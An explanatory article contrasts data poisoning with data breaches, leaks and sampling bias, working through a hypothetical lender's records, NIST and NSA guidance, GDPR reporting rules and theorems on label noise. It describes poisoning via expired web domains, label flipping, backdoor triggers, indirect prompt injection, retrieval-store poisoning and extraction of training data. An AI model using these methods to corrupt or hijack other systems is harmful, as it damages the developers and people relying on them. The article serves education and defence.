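# How data poisoning differs from data breaches, data leaks and sampling bias in machine learning

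## What can go wrong with training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine-learning model learns. An attacker adds, alters, removes or selects training examples so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2008 another group poisoned a spam filter with training messages that were labelled as spam but contained long runs of words from ordinary mail, and the filter began to block ordinary mail. Researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, translation systems, malware detectors and large language models, whose developers gather much of their training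 text from the public web.

People often confuse data poisoning with three other problems that can affect the same data. A data breach is unauthorised access to data or unauthorised copying of it. A data leak occurs when those who hold data accidentally expose it, whether or not anyone copies it. Sampling bias is an unintended mismatch between the data collected and the population of interest, which arises because some cases were more likely than others to be included.

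### From records to a model

A hypothetical lender holds 10,000 records of past loans, 1,000 from each of ten regions. Each record gives the borrower's region, some personal details and a label, either "repaid" or "defaulted". For each region, the lender's model predicts the most common label among that region's records, and the lender approves an applicant when the prediction is "repaid". A real credit model uses many more facts about each applicant, but this one is simple enough that anyone can work out by counting how a change to the records affects the predictions.

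The lender begins by collecting records from its branches, but developers of larger systems often collect data from sources that somebody else controls. Some image datasets, for instance, are lists of web addresses, and the picture at an address can change between when the curator lists it and when a developer downloads it. An attacker who buys expired domains on such a list can often gain enough control to poison the dataset for about $1,000, and in some cases for as little as $60, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

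The lender then filters out duplicates, incomplete entries and records that look wrong, and labels what is left. Its labels come from its own repayment history, but in other fields an outside process supplies them. For example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware, and antivirus software then labels it as malicious or not, so an attacker may control an example without controlling its label. Large language models mostly train without human labels in the first phase, because they learn to predict a missing part of a text from the rest.

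The lender stores the finished file, perhaps for months, and trains the model on it. In general, a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to minimise its errors on the training examples. The lender's algorithm only has to count labels. Once the model has passed its tests, the lender deploys it, which means using its predictions on new applicants.

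As new loans join the file and economic conditions change, the lender eventually retrains the model. Each round adds data that nobody has checked, so the NSA calls for fresh verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. Vassilev and colleagues describe this risk in industrial plants, where operators often retrain their attack detectors on signals recorded during normal operation because those signals drift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is learning, and the detector will later miss a real attack.

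### What "secure" and "breach" mean

Security specialists describe harm to data in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) calls the three pillars of information security. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) defines its loss as unauthorised disclosure.

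Integrity means that data change only in authorised ways and that people can rely on them. The federal standard emphasises guarding against improper modification or destruction. The definition NSA uses gives more emphasis to reliability and includes provenance, the record of where data came from and who has changed them.

Availability means that authorised people can access the data when they need them. Ransomware is a familiar threat to availability. ENISA (2023), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes it as an attack in which the attackers take control of an organisation's assets and demand payment to make them available again.

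Research on attacks against models uses the same terms with a different meaning. Vassilev and colleagues use "availability poisoning" for attacks that make a model so inaccurate overall that nobody can use it, even though the training file may remain fully accessible.

Official definitions of "breach" and "leak" vary. In 2023, ENISA distinguished them by cause, defining a breach as a deliberate attack aimed at stealing data and a leak as the result of a misconfiguration, a vulnerability or human error. But its *Data breach* (2020) had also counted exposure through human error as a breach. *Data Confidentiality* (Fisher, Craft and colleagues, 2024) lists leaking among the ways a breach can compromise confidentiality. NIST's glossary entry *Privacy Breach* includes cases where an unauthorised person only "potentially accesses" the data, so a file left in public view may qualify even if nobody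 is known to have copied it. IEEE's *Data Breach* excludes attacks that only take a website offline, because nobody gains access to any data.

European law has the broadest definition of a breach. As ENISA notes, a personal data breach under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, as well as its disclosure. An intruder who broke into the lender's systems and rewrote real borrowers' repayment histories to mislead the model would therefore both cause a legal breach and poison the data. The everyday meaning of a breach, unauthorised access or copying, is narrower and more useful for distinguishing breaches from poisoning.

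Sampling bias is a term from statistics and doesn't have several legal meanings, but it should be distinguished from random error. NSA defines bias as distorting a result systematically, whereas random error may distort it on any one occasion but balances out on average. For example, a clerk who occasionally types the wrong region makes random errors, while branches that never send in their records skew the data in the same direction every time.

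### Four incidents at the lender

Suppose first that a thief breaks into the lender's network and copies the file. The original records don't change, so a model trained on them after the theft would make the same predictions as one trained before it. The theft puts the borrowers at risk, because the thief can immediately use or sell their details, whether or not the lender ever trains a model.

An employee might instead put the file on a server for a colleague and forget to restrict access, exposing it without any attack. As long as the public can read the file but not change it, the data and the model stay the same. Whether harm follows depends on who finds the file. Someone may find it within the hour or never, and the lender may be unable to tell.

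If the branches in one region kept paper ledgers and never digitised them, the lender's file would have 9,000 records instead of 10,000, with none from that region. Nobody falsified or changed a record, yet the model differs from the one the full set would have produced. The model's rule has no records to count for the missing region, so the lender must use a substitute, such as the most common label across the other nine regions. If borrowers in the missing region mostly behave differently, the substitute will be wrong for them. For as long as it uses the model, the lender will refuse people who would have repaid, or lend to people who will default.

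In the last incident, a fraudster inserts false records. Suppose most borrowers in one region default, and the fraudster adds a batch of invented loans there, all marked "repaid". This changes the file as a whole but leaves the genuine records intact. The model changes only if the batch is big enough to make "repaid" the most common label in that region. The more defaults outnumber repayments in the genuine records, the more false loans this takes. Even a large batch has no immediate effect, because the deployed model still uses the old counts. The lender loses money after it retrains the model and starts approving applicants it would otherwise have refused, including the fraudster's accomplices.

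| Incident | Who acted? | Did the data change? | Does the model change? | When does harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the file (data breach) | An outsider, on purpose | No | No | From the moment of copying, with or without a model |
| The file sits on a public server (data leak) | An employee, by mistake | No, if the public can only read it | No | When somebody finds and misuses it, which may be never |
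| One region never digitised its records (sampling bias) | Nobody with any design on the model | No record changed, but 1,000 are missing from the start | Yes, compared with a model trained on all the records | With the first wrong decision in that region, and at each later one |
| A fraudster inserts false records (data poisoning) | A fraudster, on purpose | Yes, the file gains false records | Yes, if they change a region's commonest label | After the lender retrains and uses the new model |

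The four incidents can be grouped by intent or by their effect on the model. Someone deliberately caused the theft (a data breach) and the fraud (data poisoning), but not the problems with the public server (a data leak) or the paper ledgers (sampling bias). The fraud and the paper ledgers can both lead the model to make wrong predictions for a region, and a rejected applicant could not tell from the rejection which had caused it.

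### Data leakage, evasion and prompt injection

In machine learning, "data leakage" usually means that information from the test set has reached the training set, not that data has been exposed to outsiders. Developers hold some examples back to measure how a model does on cases it has not seen, so the measurement is unreliable if the model has seen them. Suppose the lender holds back 2,000 records for testing, but some loans appear in both the training and test records. The counting rule would gain little from that, but a more flexible model could memorise individual loans, score well on the repeated ones, and then do worse on real applicants than it did on the test. To guard against such overlap, NSA recommends dividing the data into training, development and evaluation sets with no examples in common, and removing duplicates, including near-copies that differ only in formatting or an abbreviation.

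In another sense of the word, which does concern confidentiality, a trained model can leak parts of its training data to people who query it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the developer kept the data secret throughout training. Attackers have extracted training text from language models by entering suitable openings and examining the continuations. The lender's model can reveal very little because it only outputs "repaid" or "defaulted" for a whole region.

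In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and changes the input to a finished model so that it gets that particular case wrong. An applicant from a region with many defaults could evade the lender's model by giving a false address in a region with few. The model stays the same, so predictions for honest applicants don't change. Vassilev and colleagues report a real case from 2022 in which, according to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past the face recognition of the identity service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

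Poisoning can give a model a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The attacker has to plant examples with the trigger before training and present the trigger afterwards. Somebody who saw only the second step might mistake the attack for evasion, but the trigger works because of what the model learned in training.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models in use. A developer typically writes instructions for the model, and the application joins them to text from less trusted sources, such as a user's message or a web page. Because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, an attacker can hide commands in the data. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the commands in a document that the application will fetch, instead of sending them to the model directly.

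Poisoning is most understandably confused with indirect prompt injection, because in both cases somebody may plant text on a web page and wait. They differ in when the model processes the text. In prompt injection, an assistant fetches the page while answering a question, and the text affects that answer without changing the model's parameters. In poisoning, a developer scrapes the page into a training set, where the text can change the parameters, and deleting the page afterwards does not reverse the change.

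Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents in a separate store before it answers. Some researchers use the term "knowledge poisoning" when an attacker slips false documents into that store. No training takes place, so this is not data poisoning under the definition above, although the wrong answers may look much the same to the user. But if a developer later trains on the stored documents, or on logs of what users typed, that text becomes training data, and an attacker who expected this could have written it to poison the model.

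## The view that poisoning differs because data is altered, not exposed

Security engineers can distinguish poisoning from breaches and leaks by the access each requires. A thief who copies the lender's file, or a stranger who finds it on a public server, has to be able to read it. A fraudster who plants false loans has to influence what goes into the file, but may never see a genuine record. On this view, breaches and leaks violate confidentiality, while poisoning violates integrity.

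### Reading the file and writing to it

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the model f* that training selects, the one with the smallest total error, as

f* = argmin over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here F is the set of models the algorithm can choose from, xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its label, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model's prediction is. The sum runs over the whole training set. Copying the file changes none of these terms, so it doesn't affect which model the algorithm selects.

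Suppose 600 of the lender's 1,000 records in one region show a default and 400 show repayment. Predicting "defaulted" for that region makes 400 errors and predicting "repaid" makes 600, so the algorithm predicts "defaulted". Copying the file does not change these counts, so it does not change the prediction. If a fraudster adds 201 invented loans marked "repaid", predicting "defaulted" makes 601 errors and predicting "repaid" still makes 600, so the prediction changes to "repaid". Deleting 201 of the default records would have the same effect, because it would leave 399 defaults and 400 repayments.

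Reading the data can still help a poisoner. A fraudster who knew the counts could add just enough loans. But such knowledge isn't essential. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who know almost nothing about a system and submit examples with wrong labels, but note that ruining a model this way may take a large share of the training data.

Altering training data doesn't necessarily require a break-in either. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and users poisoned it so quickly that the company took it down within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. In another incident that Vassilev and colleagues recount, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, and the VirusTotal malware service began to misclassify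 that family. All three systems kept learning from new submissions, so the attackers could add to the training data through the same channel as everyone else. Someone who wants to poison an image dataset could similarly use the expired web domains that the NSA warned about in 2025.

### How researchers classified the attacks

Barreno and colleagues used a network intrusion detector, which labels each network event as normal or as an intrusion, as the main example in their 2006 classification of attacks. They called an attack "causative" if it altered the training process through the training data, and "exploratory" if it probed the trained model without altering training. Causative attacks include what researchers now call data poisoning. In 2012, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* used the same distinction.

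Their classification also sorted attacks by how specific they were, from a single chosen intrusion to any intrusion, and by which security property they violated. An integrity attack got intrusions past the detector. An availability attack caused so many errors of every kind that the detector became effectively unusable, and its administrators might switch it off.

Four years later, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, applied the scheme to spam filters. One of their hypothetical spammers wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" While the filter is collecting training mail, the spammer sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages contain the same words, so a filter that ignores word order can't tell them apart. Once it has learned to treat the harmless message as ordinary mail,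 it is more likely to let the pitch through. The plan works only if the filter retrains before the sales campaign starts, and it works less well for words that strongly suggest spam, such as "Viagra".

That is a causative integrity attack, whereas the 2008 attack on a spam filter was a causative availability attack. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues found that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. "Availability" here means general usefulness, since the program still ran. By 2025, Vassilev and colleagues judged that developers can usually detect such damage from a fall in accuracy and other standard measures. They considered attacks on a few chosen cases much harder to defend against.

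"Integrity" also has a special meaning in this research. Barreno and colleagues define an integrity attack as successful when harmful input gets past the classifier and reaches whatever it protects. Vassilev and colleagues define it as successful when the model makes the predictions an attacker wants. Neither definition refers to the training data, so both cover evasion, which changes only the input to a finished model. The label "integrity attack" alone therefore can't distinguish poisoning from evasion.

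The NIST taxonomy's list of attacker capabilities reflects the difference between reading data and writing it. Data poisoning requires "training data control", the ability to insert or modify training examples. Most privacy attacks require only "query access", the ability to submit inputs to a model and see its outputs.

Confidentiality was a later addition to this line of work. Barreno and colleagues mentioned in 2006 that an attacker might try to make a learning system reveal its internal state, but both of their classifications listed only integrity and availability as properties an attack could violate. Vassilev and colleagues add "privacy compromise", which covers information revealed by a deployed model. They leave ordinary attacks on the computers around the model to traditional cybersecurity, and exclude flaws that arise without an adversary. Their taxonomy therefore covers neither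 the theft of the lender's file nor the missing records from the region whose branches never digitised their ledgers. To contrast a breach with poisoning, engineers need terms from both general information security and the study of attacks on machine learning.

### When data escape through the model

When a trained model leaks its training data to people who query it, confidentiality fails even though nobody has accessed the stored records. The queries don't change the model.

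The leak is possible because models memorise some of their training data. A language model is trained to predict each word of a passage from the words before it, and it can do so by memorising the passage. Memorising may also improve a model's accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work on learning problems in which a model must memorise some examples to perform nearly as well as possible on new ones. For instance, a rare case may appear only once in the training set, leaving the model no broader pattern to learn.

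The simplest way to exploit this is membership inference, in which the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training set. Training lowers the model's loss on the examples it sees, so the loss tends to be lower on those examples than on others. The attacker measures the model's loss on the record and guesses that the record was in the training set if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average for training examples. Another method, which takes more computation, is to train many substitute models, some with the record and some without, and check which group the real model resembles more.

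Showing that someone's record was in a model's training set can reveal sensitive information. If the model was trained on data from a study of patients with a rare disease, for example, that person probably has the disease. Membership inference can also help an attacker extract text from a language model. The attacker generates many passages and uses membership inference to pick out those the model probably memorised.

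Other attacks, which researchers call property inference, reveal facts about the dataset as a whole. A crude version works even on the lender's simple model. Anyone who queries it about a region learns whether defaults or repayments are more common among that region's records, though the answer doesn't identify any borrower.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on this sort of leakage. It requires training to be random in a controlled way, so that adding or removing one record has little effect on the result. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, M is the training procedure and O is any set of possible results, the basic definition requires

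P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ O]

When ε is 0.1, one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10%. Larger values protect less but usually allow a more accurate model. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, according to Vassilev and colleagues. At that value e^ε is about 330 million, so the bound guarantees very little on its own. The actual leakage may be far smaller, because the bound describes the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the leakage as well, for example by planting unusual made-up records in the training set and checking whether the model's output reveals them.

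Differential privacy also weakens the contrast between reading and writing data. It limits how much any one record can affect the model, so an attacker learns little about that record from the model, and a poisoner gains little by inserting it. Researchers have therefore proposed it as a defence against targeted poisoning, although the guarantee weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. Leakage and poisoning require different kinds of access, but both rely on a model's sensitivity to individual examples, and a poisoner can sometimes use that sensitivity to make a leak worse.

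### Which incidents the lender would have to report

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach, in Article 4(12), covers both exposure and alteration. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the regulation, divides breaches into three types in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), and one incident can involve all three. A confidentiality breach exposes personal data, an integrity breach alters it, and an availability breach destroys it or cuts off access.

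If a clerk accidentally pasted the wrong column over the borrowers' repayment histories, the lender would legally have suffered an integrity breach, even though nobody had tried to mislead the model.

An organisation covered by the GDPR must notify its national data protection authority of a breach unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The deadline is 72 hours after the organisation becomes aware of the breach, according to CookieLawInfo, a website about privacy compliance. If the risk to people is high, the organisation must generally tell them too.

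Under many US state laws, the duty to notify depends instead on whether somebody acquired personal information without authorisation. The states differ over which information they cover, and in some the duty also depends on whether harm is likely. The table applies the GDPR and a typical acquisition rule to the four incidents, assuming both cover the lender's records.

| Incident | Must the lender notify an authority under the GDPR? | Must it give notice under a US state law based on acquisition? |
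|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the file (data breach) | Yes, because borrowers' personal and financial details are in a thief's hands | Yes |
| The file sits on a public server (data leak) | Yes, unless harm is unlikely, for example because access logs show that nobody opened the file | Only if somebody obtained the data |
| One region never digitised its records (sampling bias) | No, because there was no breach of security | No |
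| A fraudster inserts false records (data poisoning) | It depends on how the fraudster did it and whether real people's data changed | No, unless the fraudster also took personal information |

The poisoning case is the hardest to classify under the GDPR. If the fraudster invents both the borrowers and the loans and submits them through a branch's normal application process, there is probably no personal data breach to report, because no real person's data have changed and nobody has seen the genuine records. If the fraudster instead breaks into the database to insert the same loans, he or she may gain access to real borrowers' records, and that access can be a breach even if nothing is copied. Attaching the false loans to real people would also alter their personal data, and lenders could refuse them credit if the loans appeared as defaults.

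The duty to report therefore depends on how poisoning affects people's data, not the model. The 201 invented loans could reverse the lender's prediction for a whole region without having to be reported, but a single false default in a real borrower's history could require a report even if every prediction stayed the same. Poisoning training data that contain no personal data, such as many malware collections, isn't a personal data breach, however much damage it does.

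The EU may soon require organisations to report fewer data breaches. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*, it would raise the threshold for notifying an authority to match the one for notifying individuals, and create a single reporting platform run by ENISA. The Council of the EU announced its position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *Digital Rulebook* (2026) that the Council would keep the higher threshold, under which organisations report only breaches likely to cause a high risk to people. The Council would also extend the deadline to 96 hours and replace the single platform with a national entry point in each member state.

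These changes are not yet law. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission in three-way talks known as trilogue, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) noted on 3 November 2026 that no right or obligation had changed. Under the proposed threshold, the lender would probably still have to report the theft. It might not have to report the public server if only a few people had opened the file and the details in it were limited.

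### Why sampling bias doesn't fit

The missing ledgers fit neither side of the engineers' distinction. Nobody changed the lender's records or read them without permission, and all 9,000 may be accurate. The file is still confidential and available to authorised staff. It has also kept its integrity, if integrity only means that nobody has made an unauthorised change.

That narrow definition of integrity also misses some poisoning. The people who tried to retrain Gmail's filter were allowed to send email, and someone who buys an expired domain is allowed to change the pictures on it. The broader definition, which also requires that people can rely on the data, counts these cases as failures of integrity. But the lender can't rely on its file for decisions about the missing region either, so that definition would put an accident of record-keeping in the same category as an attack.

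Vassilev and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an integrity violation as deliberate interference. That definition excludes the missing ledgers because nobody left them out to mislead the model. The exclusion therefore depends on people's intentions rather than on who could read or write the data.

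## The view that poisoning differs because someone chooses what to corrupt

Learning theorists, who study mathematically what a model can learn from a given kind of data, distinguish an attack from an accident by whether someone chooses which examples to corrupt. This distinction separates poisoning from errors and gaps that arise without an attacker. It doesn't cover breaches and leaks, because they don't corrupt data.

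### Two tests

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, distinguishes poisoning from noise by whether an adversary selects the examples to corrupt and whether it has a budget in advance, meaning a limit on how many examples it can corrupt. A poisoner selects the examples and has such a budget. Under noise, whether the adversary can tamper with an example is determined at random as the example is generated, and there is no budget to plan around. The "adversary" may be a person or a faulty process that theorists treat as an opponent.

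A fraudster who can change 510 labels and chooses which ones is poisoning the data, while a clerk at the lender who occasionally types the wrong label is adding noise.

Diochnos's chapter is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Most of its theorems are decades old, but the distinction between noise and poisoning is a convention that Diochnos adopts for clarity. Some earlier researchers treated poisoning as an extreme form of noise.

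### The same 510 errors, scattered or concentrated

To count errors exactly, suppose every label in the lender's original file is correct and all borrowers within a region behave alike. Each region's 1,000 labels then agree, and the lender's rule of predicting the most common label is right about every applicant.

Suppose 510 labels, or 5.1% of the file, flip at random. About 51 of them fall in each region, leaving about 949 correct labels there. Reversing a region's majority takes 501 wrong labels, so the model still makes no errors.

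A fraudster with the same 510 flips would put them all in one region. That region would then have 510 wrong labels and 490 correct ones, so the model would be wrong about everyone who applies from there. If applicants come equally from the ten regions, the model would be wrong in 10% of cases. Reversing a region takes only 501 flips, so 1,002 flips could reverse two regions and raise the error to 20%.

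Diochnos proves a general version for models that, like the lender's, assign one label to each of several groups. An attacker who can change slightly more than a fraction ε/2 of the labels can force an error of at least ε. The attacker picks groups that together contain at least a fraction ε of all cases and flips just over half the labels in each. The proof assumes that each group is small and the training set is large.

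Real borrowers in a region don't all behave alike, so the fraudster needs to flip fewer labels. In the region with 600 defaults and 400 repayments, flipping 101 default labels is enough to change the prediction. Random flips at a rate of 5.1% would turn about 31 defaults into repayments and 20 repayments into defaults, leaving a clear majority of about 590 defaults.

### Why a model can survive random label noise

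Let η be the probability that a label flips and R a model's true error rate. A model can disagree with a noisy label in two ways. Either the label is right and the model is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)R, or the label is wrong and the model is right, which has probability η(1 − R). If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two labels. Adding the two probabilities gives

measured disagreement = (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R

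As long as η is below one half, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so a model with a lower true error also has a lower expected disagreement, even if none of the available models is perfect. Random noise makes every good model look worse and brings the scores closer together, but it preserves their order.

At a noise rate of 5.1%, the lender's correct model disagrees with 5.1% of the labels on average, and a model that is wrong about one region disagrees with about 14.1% (5.1% + 0.898 × 10%). In the fraudster's file, the correct model disagrees with 510 labels, or 5.1%, but the model that is wrong about the attacked region disagrees with 490, or 4.9%. A training algorithm that minimises disagreement therefore selects the model that is wrong about that region.

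Random noise still increases the number of examples a learner needs to tell apart models whose scores are close. If each label is flipped with probability η, the gap between any two models' scores shrinks to 1 − 2η times its original size. Random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so the number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². At η = 0.4, the gap is a fifth of its original size and the learner needs 25 times as many examples.

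Suppose a learner chooses among |H| models, one of which is correct, and wants a true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. (This ε is a tolerated error, unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.) Diochnos shows that m examples are enough if

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

The lender picks one of two labels for each of ten regions, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models. To keep the error below 10% with 95% probability, the formula requires about 2,100 examples when there is almost no noise, 2,600 at a noise rate of 5.1%, and 53,000 at 40%. These figures are conservative. If 40% of the labels in the lender's 10,000 records flipped at random, each region would have about 400 wrong labels and 600 correct ones, so the correct label would almost certainly still be in the majority in every region.

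At a noise rate of one half, no amount of data is enough. Kearns and Vazirani explain in their textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* that every label is then a fair coin toss and carries no information about the correct label.

The learner usually doesn't know η, but it can find an upper bound from the data. If the noise is random, the best model's measured disagreement approaches η as the sample grows. Diochnos describes a procedure that tries upper bounds of 25%, 37.5%, 43.75% and so on, and stops when the best model's disagreement is comfortably below the current guess. It would stop at 25% for both the file with scattered errors and the fraudster's file. The bound is useful for the first file but misleading for the fraudster's, because the formula that uses it assumes the attacker didn't choose the examples.

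### When chance picks the records and an adversary changes them

The 510-label example combines malice with a free choice of targets. The two are separate in a hypothetical case where a bribed clerk handles a random 5.1% of the records and can flip or keep each label. The clerk would be deliberately corrupting training data, which is poisoning in the ordinary sense. But Diochnos classes this as noise, called "malicious classification noise", because chance picked the records.

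With about 51 records from each region, the clerk can't reverse any majority. Diochnos presents a general theorem by Sloan showing that a learner that minimises disagreement needs no more examples against such an adversary than against random flips at the same rate, provided the rate is below one half.

The proof starts with a file in which the clerk has flipped every label they handle, and then has the clerk restore some of them. Each restored label reduces the correct model's count of disagreements by one. It reduces any worse model's count by at most one, and may increase it by one, so the correct model's lead never shrinks. Malice doesn't increase the damage here, because the clerk can change only labels and can't choose whose labels to handle.

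A clerk who can rewrite whole records is much more dangerous. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) studied an adversary who has a fixed, independent chance to corrupt each example. The adversary knows the truth and the current state of the learning algorithm, and can replace the example with anything. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the chance of corruption reaches ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 10%, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1%. They take this to mean that 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% error in the data.

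Their proof used separate sources of positive and negative examples. Diochnos gives a single-source version that is easy to restate for the lender. Suppose the lender already knows the right prediction for nine regions and has to learn only whether borrowers in the tenth repay or default. The clerk controls a random selection of about 1,000 of the 11,000 incoming records. About 1,000 of the other 10,000, which are unaltered, come from the tenth region. The clerk replaces each record he or she controls with an invented one from the tenth region that has the wrong label.

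The file now has about 1,000 records marked "repaid" and 1,000 marked "defaulted" for that region. If the truth about the region were the opposite, the same strategy would produce the same mixture. No algorithm can distinguish the two situations, so any algorithm that is right about the region in one must be wrong in the other. That mistake affects 10% of cases. Collecting more records doesn't help, because they would also be split evenly between the two labels.

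Correct examples from the tenth region arrive at a rate of (1 − η)ε and false ones at a rate of η. The rates are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). A clerk who controls a larger share of the records than that can submit honest records for the surplus.

In this model the clerk still gets a random set of records, but the lender can tolerate far less corruption than when the clerk could change only labels, because the clerk can now move every corrupted record into the tenth region. Random selection protects a learner only if it keeps the errors scattered. This is a problem for Diochnos's first test, because an adversary can concentrate the damage without choosing which original examples to corrupt. Kearns and Li also had accidents in mind, such as hardware faults, and assumed the worst about errors because real ones can be unpredictable.

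### How much the choice of examples adds

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares Kearns and Li's adversary with one that sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to replace. Theorists call the second kind of corruption "nasty noise", although Diochnos counts it as poisoning. Under mild conditions, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee with a deterministic rule is η/(1 − η) when chance selects the examples and 2η when the adversary does, where η is the corruption rate. At a rate of 5.1%, letting the adversary choose nearly doubles that error, from about 5.4% to 10.2%. Rules that use some randomness can do better in both cases.

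The table shows how much corruption it takes to prevent a learner from guaranteeing an error below 10%.

| Who picks the examples? | What can the adversary change? | Share of examples at which the guarantee fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing, because every picked label flips | 50% |
| Chance | The label | 50% |
| Chance | The whole example | About 9.1% |
| The adversary | The label | Just over 5%, for the lender's rule |

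If an adversary can change only labels, letting it choose which examples to corrupt cuts the tolerable share of corrupted examples from almost 50% to about 5%. The choice matters less if the adversary can rewrite whole examples, because rewriting already lets it concentrate the errors.

The size of the advantage also depends on how fast the learning algorithm has to run and what it can assume about the data. With unlimited computing time, a learner can keep its error to a fixed multiple of η under either malicious or nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues prove that the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent for algorithms that must run in a reasonable time and work wherever the examples come from. Anything such an algorithm can learn with malicious noise can also be learned efficiently with nasty noise at the same rate, although the error may rise by about η.

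If the algorithm needs to work on only one known distribution of examples, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. Blanc and colleagues construct tasks that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate. Under nasty noise at, for example, a thousandth of that rate, no efficient algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy. The result relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

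The lender's counting rule belongs to a class of algorithms for which the gap is much smaller. Adding one repaid loan and one default from the same region doesn't change its predictions. Blanc and colleagues say such algorithms "ignore contradictory examples". They show how to convert an efficient one that tolerates malicious noise at one rate into one that tolerates nasty noise at just under half that rate. The lender's figures fit this pattern, at about 9.1% for malicious noise and 5% for nasty noise.

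Diochnos's budget test seems to matter less than the choice of examples. In the version of nasty noise that Blanc and colleagues use, the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, but chance determines how many. With 10,000 records and a rate of 5.1%, the number would typically be between about 488 and 532. A fraudster who needed 501 flips would have enough about two-thirds of the time. A fixed budget of 510 would guarantee that the attack works, but a successful attack does the same damage whether the budget is fixed or random.

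Errors can also concentrate without anyone choosing them. Diochnos describes noise models in which the chance of a wrong label varies between examples, for instance because some are harder for people to judge. Some developers label data with an earlier model, whose labels can be wrong more than half the time in part of the data. If faulty software at one of the lender's branches recorded 51% of a region's loans wrongly, the file could look exactly like the fraudster's, but Diochnos's tests would still class the fault as noise.

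### Sampling bias as a selection rule

Sampling bias can be just as concentrated, even when every label is correct. To describe it mathematically, theorists give each case a probability of getting into the sample. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces this approach to work that added a selection variable, s, to the usual description of the data. Let x be the facts about a case, y its label, and s = 1 if the case is in the sample. By Bayes' rule,

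P(x, y | s = 1) = P(x, y) × P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1)

If every case has the same chance of selection, the last two terms cancel and the sample resembles the population. Otherwise, the sample contains too many of the cases that were likely to get in. The correction is to weight each case by the inverse of the distortion, as in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021):

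w(x, y) = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y)

Suppose the lender serves two groups of 1,000 borrowers each. In one group 90% repay, and in the other 30% do, so the overall rate is 60%. The file includes 800 borrowers from the first group and 200 from the second. Of these, 720 + 60 = 780 repaid, so the rate in the file is 78%. If the lender used this figure to decide how much money to set aside for bad loans, it would set aside too little.

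Half of all borrowers are in the file, so P(s = 1) is 0.5. The first group's weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the second group's is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With these weights, the 720 repayments count as 450 and the 60 as 150. Together they make 600 out of a weighted total of 1,000, which matches the true rate of 60%.

*Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* (2018) explains the intuition behind the method. Someone with a 20% chance of selection also represents the 80% of similar people who were left out, so that person effectively counts five times, while someone who was certain to be selected counts once. The weights of 2.5 and 0.625 follow the same principle, but the lender has scaled them so that the total stays at 1,000.

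To correct for a biased sample during training, a developer multiplies the loss on each example by that example's weight before adding up the losses. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) describes this as the usual correction in machine learning.

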